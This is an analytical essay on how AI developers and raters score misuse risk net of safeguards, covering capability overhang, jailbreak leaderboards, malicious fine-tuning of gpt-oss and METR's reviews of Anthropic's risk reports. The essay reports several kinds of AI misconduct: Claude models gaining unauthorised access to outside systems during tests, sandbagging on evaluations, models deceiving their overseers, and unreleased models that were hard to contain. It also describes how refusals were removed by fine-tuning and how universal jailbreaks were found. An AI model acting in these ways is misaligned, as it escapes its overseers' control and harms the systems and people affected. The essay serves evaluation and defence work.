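Safeguards can be hard to separate from hazards. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model then scores 60 on a hacking test instead of 80. The filtering fits the definition of a safeguard because its purpose is to limit misuse, but it also reduces the hazard because it makes the model worse at hacking.

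If the model has no other safeguards and the test score serves as its capability score, a rater could record the filtering in three ways.

| How the rater treats the filtering | Gross score | Share remaining after safeguards | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a lower hazard | 60 | 100% | **60** |
| As a safeguard | 80 | 75% | **60** |
| As both, by mistake | 60 | 75% | 45 |

The first two methods give different gross scores but the same net score. This is the best argument for netting, because a rater who counts each measure once can get the net score right without deciding how to classify each one. The third method gives the developer credit twice for the same measure.

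A rater can still settle the gross figure by counting a measure as a reduction in hazard if it would still limit someone who had the model's weights, and as a safeguard if it wouldn't. By that test, filtering the training data lowers the hazard from 80 to 60, while a filter on the developer's own website is a safeguard. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can run those without the developer's filters. The rater should also try retraining the model on the missing material. If a small amount of training brought the score back to 80, filtering the data would be more like a safeguard than a reduction in hazard.

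Net risk also needs conventions, because it depends on who has access and how hard they try, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. So the baseline problem is a reason to define gross risk carefully, but only a weak reason to stop reporting it.

### From safeguard tests to an estimate of harm

The net scores so far have been index scores. A more ambitious approach estimates how much harm a safeguarded model would cause by tracing how people would use it to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues apply this approach to a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices carry out a large-scale attack. They define novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

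The calculation has five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need.
2. A red team, whose members are paid to break the safeguards, tries to get the assistant to fulfil these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's, and records how long each tester spent evading the safeguards.
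3. The developer adds time for account bans. Banning the testers would interrupt their work, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time it takes to get a new one, which a second team measures.
4. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, both without AI and with the unguarded assistant. They also estimate how long novices would keep trying, how many would try each year and how much damage each success would do.
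5. The developer uses the test results to work out how much longer novices would need with the safeguards in place, and how many would give up.

The fifth step rests on a simple equation:

time needed with safeguards = time needed without safeguards + time spent evading them

The developer then calculates the risk with and without the assistant:

annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

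The average takes into account that some novices would persist much longer than others. Subtracting the risk without an assistant from the risk with the safeguarded assistant gives the harm the assistant adds.

For example, suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack. With the unguarded assistant, each has a 10% chance of success after making 300 requests over 30 days. Evading the safeguards for that many requests adds 60 days. Without AI, reaching the same 10% chance takes 120 days. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody succeeds earlier and that extra time doesn't help. These numbers are invented.

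| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days needed | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Novices willing to spend that long | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Attacks added by the assistant** | – | **3.8** | **0.3** |

The safeguards in this example slow misuse rather than block a fixed share of attempts, and most novices give up. The same 60-day delay would do much less to stop a well-funded group prepared to work for years, so the net figure applies only to the attackers in the calculation.

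To get 0.3, the developer must first estimate what the assistant would do without safeguards. Anyone who calculates a net number this way already has a gross estimate and could publish both.

Clymer and colleagues also allow for the possibility that the safeguards will get worse. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to use the jailbreak. The plan would fail against an attack that needed only a few requests or a few days, and they leave that problem open.

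They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. For example, it assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although a helpful assistant might attract more attackers. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make each of them cautious. However, a developer that keeps overestimating the risk will raise false alarms and impose safeguards it doesn't need. Even so, this is a better way to calculate net risk than multiplying two benchmark scores, because each input refers to something in the world and critics can dispute it separately.

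### Safeguards in a chain of events

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in Paris, has built more detailed models of how AI could increase cybercrime. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe the general approach as a combination of mapping the paths from hazards to harms and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. In SaferAI's cyber models, the annual damage from one type of attack is

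number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers break down the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting files. They first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

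A safeguard can enter this chain at several points. Account bans might reduce the number of attempts, refusals might lower the chance of success at a step where the attacker needs the model's help, and a victim's backups might reduce the damage. The effect on the total depends on the other steps. Suppose attackers can get into a network through either a deceptive email or a software flaw, and each method works 40% of the time. If they can try both, their chance of getting in is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. A safeguard that cuts the success rate for software flaws from 40% to 10% lowers that chance to 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. The success rate for software flaws falls by three-quarters, but successful break-ins fall by only about 28%, because deceptive emails still work. A net score that multiplied capability by the leak rate for software flaws would greatly overstate the safeguard's effect.

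SaferAI's published cyber figures don't yet subtract the effect of developers' safeguards, because SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system. To set limits, Murray and colleagues propose translating an overall risk limit into a limit for each scenario, calculating how much mitigation is needed to stay below each limit, and comparing that with the measured effect of the mitigations in place.

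The first results are promising but show that the method still needs a lot of work. In seven of the nine scenarios Murray and colleagues modelled, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimates fell. The researchers attribute these decreases partly to the language models they used as simulated experts. The models predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages.

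Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, where they expected a larger increase than the simulated experts did. Using people for everything would be slow, because one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from specialists who are hard to find. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify which estimates they disagree with, which is harder with a verdict such as "low".

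### What the modellers have not solved

Jackson and colleagues set out to list the open questions in AI risk modelling, and several of them bear directly on a net number.

Most current risk models treat the factors as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each succeed half the time and are independent, an attack that needs both succeeds 25% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 50% of the time, so assuming independence halves the estimated risk. Measuring these correlations is hard because a model with ten factors has 45 pairs.

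Another problem is that modellers can study only some of the possible attacks, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a developer find the most important safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Most models also treat attackers and defenders as fixed, although in practice both keep adapting.

Finally, nobody can check the estimates against past events, as engineers can with flood models, because the AI catastrophes being estimated have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as comparing a risk model's predictions with controlled studies of how much AI helps novice hackers. They also suggest testing how much the result changes when each input changes.

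The workshop participants favoured running several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and treating differences between the results as information. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage even though the same safeguard reduces it most in both. Risk models may therefore become useful for choosing safeguards well before they can support a published score for each AI system. Until then, a net figure in deaths or dollars should come with a range and a list of the attacks it covers.

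### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

If risk estimates are this uncertain, developers could ignore them and rely on capability tests. Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise that combines capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under one risk threshold in US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

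Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because society cares about harm, and capability is only a rough guide to it. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But capability tests are much more reliable than risk estimates. They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

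To apply this advice to the fictional models, suppose a company accepts a net score of up to 30, and its standard safeguards stop 60% of harmful attempts. A model with a capability of 30 or less is acceptable without safeguards. The standard safeguards are enough up to a capability of 75, because 75 × 0.40 = 30. The company can therefore set capability thresholds at 30 and 75, and require standard safeguards above the first and stronger ones above the second. Model B, with a capability of 80, would need safeguards that stop at least 62.5% of harmful attempts.

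In this scheme, the company uses the net figure to set capability thresholds, which staff then apply to each new model without making a fresh risk estimate. If the standard safeguards turned out to stop only 40% of attempts, the company would have to lower the second threshold from 75 to 50. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these choices but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

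Since 2024, companies have mostly followed the last part of this advice by using capability thresholds, and OpenAI's 2025 change of format put even more weight on them. But companies have seldom followed the first part, which would mean saying what probability of a given harm is unacceptable. Jackson and colleagues found in September 2026 that the thresholds in use were still largely qualitative or based on capability, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that are too vague to enforce consistently.

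Lawmakers have partly quantified AI risk. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A risk threshold needs numbers for both severity and probability, but this definition gives only severity. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what they are.

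Researchers have made more progress on methods for estimating risk than companies and lawmakers have on setting limits. Besides SaferAI's work, Jackson and several colleagues proposed a network of linked probabilities for estimating whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a set risk threshold. The network includes safeguards and defences as separate factors. Crossing the threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment, but a regulator or a company would first have to choose the threshold.

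## What happens when capability grows behind the safeguards?

A company that limits its net score to 20 can keep releasing more capable models as long as its safeguards improve just as fast. A reader who saw only the net scores would see no change. Capability overhang is the dangerous capability missing from such a score, either because safeguards hold it back or because tests have not drawn it out. People in AI also use "overhang" for spare computing power that a better algorithm could suddenly exploit, and for useful abilities that most customers have not discovered.

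### How a constant score hides growth

If the net score is capability times leak rate, a developer who wants to keep it constant needs

leak rate = net score ÷ capability

The table shows a series of models that all have a net score of 20, on a scale with no upper limit. Whenever capability doubles, the leak rate must halve to keep the score at 20.

| Capability | Leak rate needed | Attempts the safeguards must stop | Score if every safeguard fails |
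|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 40 |
| 80 | 25% | 75% | 80 |
| 160 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 160 |

Each doubling requires stopping half the leaks that remain, and those are probably the harder ones to stop. The third column makes the job look easier each time because it shows how many more attempts must be stopped out of every 100, which falls from 50 for the first doubling to 12.5 for the last. If every safeguard fails, the leak rate is 100% and the score equals the whole capability.

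Smaller safeguard failures also do more damage when the model behind them is more capable. Here are the three fictional models again, first as published, then with safeguards that stop 10 percentage points fewer attempts, and then with no safeguards.

| | Published net score | Safeguards stop 10 points fewer | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Model B | 20 | 28 | 80 |
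| Model C | 25 | 30 | 50 |

If the safeguards weaken by 10 points, A and B are no longer tied, but Model C still looks worst. At about 17 points, B matches C, and beyond that B is the riskiest of the three. The published scores don't show that the ranking can change this way.

### How hidden capability becomes usable

If a model's weights are stolen or released, people can run it without its developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. The model still has its trained refusals, so the leak rate won't necessarily jump to 100% straight away.

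Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. They can also teach it new skills, which may make it more dangerous than the developer's gross score indicated. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, and this can also bring out hidden capabilities. OpenAI counts enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as changes that can call for a new assessment, because the existing reports on capabilities and safeguards may no longer apply.

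When someone finds a better way to prompt the model, or connects it to better tools, every user of that method gets a more capable system. Such improvements in elicitation don't require anyone to defeat a safeguard.

Developers also switch safeguards off themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models were running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is normal for such tests. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, so the incidents were rare. But a net score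 for the public product could not have covered them, because it subtracts safeguards that were absent from these tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to do what a determined attacker might do after the release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of other open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although attackers can retrain that version.

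The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general ability. They also trained two versions of it to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with a web browser, and the other in hacking, with a browser and a command-line terminal. The hacking version practised on 264 challenges, mostly from security competitions.

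Before fine-tuning, the released model scored zero on two of the tests. It refused to answer a biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In simulated computer networks, where it had to chain together the steps of an attack, it wasn't good enough to score without hints.

After fine-tuning, the biology version rose from zero to above the human experts' score of about 20% on the written test, but the hacking version still scored zero in the simulated networks. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The hacking version failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches. A net score would have recorded the two original zeros in the same way, even though the model had considerable hidden knowledge in biology and very little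 in hacking.

The results were reassuring at the time. Even after the extra training, the biology version remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 model on one of the company's own biology tests, by a single point, and lost on all the others. On four outside biology tests, it did about as well on average as o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

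Wallace and colleagues also tested one safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology performance. A rater who lowered the risk score because the filtering sounded sensible would have given OpenAI credit for a safeguard that had little effect.

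This was a much better estimate of gross risk than a refusal rate, but it was not an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might get further, including larger training datasets, more sophisticated tools and training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so their comparison understates what those models could do.

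Wallace and colleagues also advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that of existing models. They warn that if developers look only at marginal risk, a series of small steps could take open-weight models to a High or Critical level without any single release looking important. For example, ten releases that each add 5 points of capability add 50 points in total. Subtracting existing risk can therefore hide growth in much the same way as subtracting safeguards.

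The reassurance also applied only to the models of its time. In August 2025 OpenAI could say that even a well-funded attacker who got past the refusals would find little dangerous capability. Thirteen months later it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so the same experiment on Astra would start from a far more dangerous model.

### The elicitation gap

The gross score can be too low, because someone with better methods could get more out of a model than its testers did. This difference is called the elicitation gap, and it is why OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound. The company has committed to watching for new techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. It also matches its testing to the access people will have, so it fine-tunes a model during testing if it plans to release the weights.

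A model might also do badly on capability tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects this, it can either find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

Netting makes underestimates of capability look small. Suppose testers give a model a capability score of 60, and a year later someone with better tools gets a score of 80 from the same model. If the safeguards' leak rate is 25%, the net score rises from 15 to 20. If the leak rate is 1%, it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which few readers would notice. The testers missed 20 points of capability in both cases. Good safeguards do reduce the harm from such a mistake, but only as long as they keep working.

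Testing may also be getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest risk report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability are saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the tests no longer show how much better a new model is.

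A saturated test can make a net score fall while risk rises. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 and has a leak rate of 20%, for a net score of 19. Its successor is twice as capable but also scores 95, because the test has almost no harder questions. The developer cuts the leak rate to 15%, and the published net score falls to about 14. On a scale with room for the improvement, the successor's capability would be 190 and its net score 28.5, which is 50% higher than its predecessor's.

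### METR's review of Anthropic's "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. If such severe misalignment did go unnoticed, Anthropic claims only that mitigation of the resulting harm is "somewhat likely".

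Harm of this sort requires a model that is able to cause it, inclined to cause it, and not stopped. A "low" rating can therefore mean that the model is unable to cause the harm, not inclined to, or likely to be stopped, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

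The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples the company left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone working only from the public report would have given the safeguards too much credit.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report, so it is an informed second reading of Anthropic's evidence rather than a separate measurement of its models. They did not have the wider access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

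A verdict of "low" is not enough without the reason for it. The verdict lasts until the safeguards fail if it depends on them, but it may last only until the next model if it depends on limited capability. Model A's net score is 20 because the model can't do much, and its safeguards stop only 20% of attempts. A successor with the same safeguards and Model B's capability would score 80 × 0.80 = 64.

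Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic is therefore uncertain about the reason METR found most convincing, and progress in AI tends to weaken that reason.

If METR is right, the overhang in July 2026 was also smaller than a worried reader might have assumed, because the models could not have done that much harm even with weak safeguards. Readers need a capability figure to see this.

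In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. It criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model for its small sample and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work.

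In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's description of the risk had moved only from "very low" to "low", while its view of the models' abilities had changed much more.

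### Models that the public ratings never see

The most capable models may have no public rating. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

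The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But there is other evidence that much stronger internal models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mills also attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models.

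Raters who test public products can't include any of this. Under the multiplication formula, an unreleased model would get a perfect net score for misuse by the public, because the public can't access it. The remaining danger comes from theft, misuse by staff and what the model does on its own. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot external assessment of the risks from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's August report also covers an internal model, identified only as Model 2.

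The public sees little of the underlying evidence, however. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the group share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, but it encourages publishing only a net verdict. A broad capability level, such as Astra's Critical rating, reveals much less than the detailed evidence would.

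### Would a good net estimate already include overhang?

Supporters of netting can reasonably reply that hidden capability does harm only if the safeguards fail, so a sound estimate of net risk should include the chance that they will. On this view, overhang is a problem with net scores that leave out this chance, not with netting itself.

The arithmetic partly bears this out. Let *p* be the chance that every safeguard fails during the period the score covers. Then

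expected score = (1 − *p*) × capability × leak rate + *p* × capability

A 10% chance of total failure gives Model B a score of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 and Model A a score of 20.5. The models no longer tie, and the more capable one correctly scores as riskier.

| Chance of total failure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 5% | 20.25 | 23 | 26.25 |
| 10% | 20.5 | 26 | 27.5 |
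| 20% | 21 | 32 | 30 |

*p* is hard to choose. Model C is the riskiest when *p* is 10% and Model B when it is 20%, and the ranking changes at about 14%. Few raters could say with confidence which side of 14% a real set of safeguards is on. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even over a few months. Developers also don't always know the current state of their own safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic revised its February verdict for the worse after discovering that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors.

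The chance of failure probably also rises with capability. OpenAI studies whether models can undermine their own safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. An estimate of *p* based on last year's models could therefore be too optimistic for this year's.

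Even if *p*, the chance of total failure, stays the same, halving the leak rate does not offset a doubling of capability. Suppose Model B's successor has a capability of 160 and a leak rate of 12.5%. Its ordinary net score is still 20, but with a 10% chance of total failure its expected score is 34, up from 26. To get back to 26, the developer would also have to cut the chance of total failure to about 4%. A test that counts successful jailbreaks mostly measures progress on reducing leaks, which is a different task from making total failure less likely.

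An expected score also averages two very different situations. Model B scores 20 in a normal year and 80 in a year when its safeguards collapse, so its expected score of 26 describes neither. Averages are less useful here than for an insurer with thousands of unrelated policies, because one jailbreak may work on several models at once and nobody can recall stolen weights.

The reply is therefore right in principle, and it rules out treating every capability behind the safeguards as if it were already accessible. But readers need to see the capability score and the assumed chance of failure to check whether a rater has accounted for the overhang properly. If the rater published the capability score of 80 and the 10% chance of failure beside the 26, a reader who found 10% too optimistic could substitute 20% and get 32.

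## How reliable is the safeguard figure?

A score that allows for total failure needs both the safeguards' everyday leak rate and the chance that they all fail at once. Raters estimate both mainly by having people try to break the safeguards, and the results depend heavily on who tries, how long they try and what they ask for.

### How long safeguards have held

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's experts tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, roughly 40 times as long. They could use a publicly known weakness against the first system but needed a new method for the second. The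 institute expects a novice would take far longer.

This is a large improvement, and the institute credits it to extra layers of safeguards, better monitoring and faster repairs. But the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. An expert with a free day could therefore get dangerous help from either system, so both would have a high leak rate for that expert. For someone who gives up after an hour, the second system's leak rate might be close to zero. To convert hours of effort into a leak rate, the rater also needs to know how patient attackers are, which Clymer and colleagues had to ask experts to estimate.

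Protection also varied widely by topic and by system. Biology was among the best-defended topics, and the institute often got help with other kinds of misuse much more easily. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Basic, widely available methods broke the safeguards on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Safeguards on open-weight models failed very quickly. The institute attributes most of these differences to how much work each company had put into its defences.

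In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A rater therefore has to measure each model's safeguards and can't assume that a more capable model has better ones, even though that is true among Models A, B and C.

Protection varies by topic, so the calculation also has to multiply each field's capability score by the leak rate for that field. A model might score 80 for biology and 30 for hacking, and leak 2% of attempts in one field and 40% in the other. Multiplying its average capability (55) by its average leak rate (21%) gives about 12. If the 2% rate applies to biology, the net scores are 1.6 for biology and 12 for hacking, which average about 7. If it applies to hacking, they are 32 and 0.6, which average about 16.

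### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models, seeking help in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives, and hacking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 attacks that combined known jailbreak techniques at random and 500 combinations that an experienced tester put together. It calls an attack universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in at least one field.

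| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume the attacker has FAR.AI's own tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. The models ranked in the same order when Timm and colleagues estimated the costs in other ways.

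Two of the four models resisted the attacks tested, but FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement of the results, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short test.

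Still, the results are good evidence that safeguards can become much stronger. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) described frontier mitigations as "nascent". Timm and colleagues trace the strongest defences they tested to layered systems that Anthropic first deployed in May of that year and OpenAI in July, and that both companies kept improving. The two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood FAR.AI's tests.

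Other tests in 2026 found gaps of a similar size. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave answers that broke the rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the topic.

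Differences this large justify a coarse safeguard rating, such as strong or weak. Netting asks for more, because the formula needs a percentage.

A correct percentage for one model may also be a poor guide to total harm. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can turn to Grok 4.5, so FAR.AI argues that security across the industry depends greatly on the capable models with the weakest safeguards that attackers can use. The UK AI Security Institute sees more value in guarding the best models, even if others are poorly guarded. Good safeguards at the frontier can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare.

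### Fixed questions and persistent attackers

A refusal rate measured on a fixed list of questions doesn't account for people who reword their requests. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses the term "Resilience Gap" for the difference between a model's safety score in normal use and its score under attack. If Model B refused 95% of plainly worded requests but only 75% of disguised ones, the gap would be 20 points. A rater who used the 95% figure would give Model B a net score of 4, while one who used the 75% figure would give it 20.

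Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of getting through at least once = 1 − (1 − leak rate)^(number of attempts)

The next table multiplies that chance by the capability score for each of the three fictional models, rounded to whole numbers.

| Attempts per attacker | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
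| 1 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 24 | 35 | 38 |
| 5 | 25 | 61 | 48 |
| 10 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

As attackers make more attempts, each net score rises towards the gross score. Models A and B have the same net score if attackers give up after one attempt, but B's is three times A's if they try ten times. The calculation probably overstates how fast the scores rise, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse similar ones, and because developers can ban accounts. Even so, a single-attempt figure, such as the chance of a break that Gray Swan reports, can't be used as a leak rate without an assumption about how many times attackers will try.

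The choice of attacks matters at least as much as their number. Only 6.3% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the attacks an experienced tester chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The tester mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The attacks were not tailored to any one model, so someone who concentrated on a single model might do better.

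Artificial Analysis includes a test with common adversarial techniques in its Safety Index and plans to add more sophisticated ones. Adding them will make the index more realistic but will also lower some scores, even if the models stay the same.

The grading also adds error. FAR.AI used an automated system to decide whether each attack had worked, then had five of its experts check 600 responses. The system had missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in hacking. If Model B's leak rate of 25% came from a grader that missed a third of all successes, the true rate would be about 37%, and the net score would be 30 instead of 20. Timm and colleagues argue that these misses don't affect the comparison between models, which seems right given how far apart the models were, but they do affect a net score because it is calculated from the leak rate itself.

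Other errors make safeguards look weaker than they are. The grader also counted some failed attacks as successes, most often in chemistry, at 7.6%. A model can also comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. FAR.AI judged whether answers were relevant and usable but did not directly check their accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbroken models remain nearly as accurate as unguarded ones, which suggests that this second error is small for the strongest attacks.

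### Scores that go out of date

A leak rate measures the safeguards as they were on the day of the test. FAR.AI's results date from the week of 13 July 2026, and by late November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out, but safeguards can also change between releases.

Anthropic, for example, can adjust the classifiers on Fable 5 without retraining the model, and says they may change in response to feedback. It says it blocks many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin should let fewer dangerous requests through but annoy more legitimate users, so the company will always have some reason to reduce it.

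New versions don't always bring better protection. FAR.AI's expert attacks found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the number stayed about the same or rose. Someone who read only the biology results would have thought that the safeguards had improved in every field. A jailbreak that was already public for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

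Repairs to safeguards depend on the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updates and do not guarantee that they will act.

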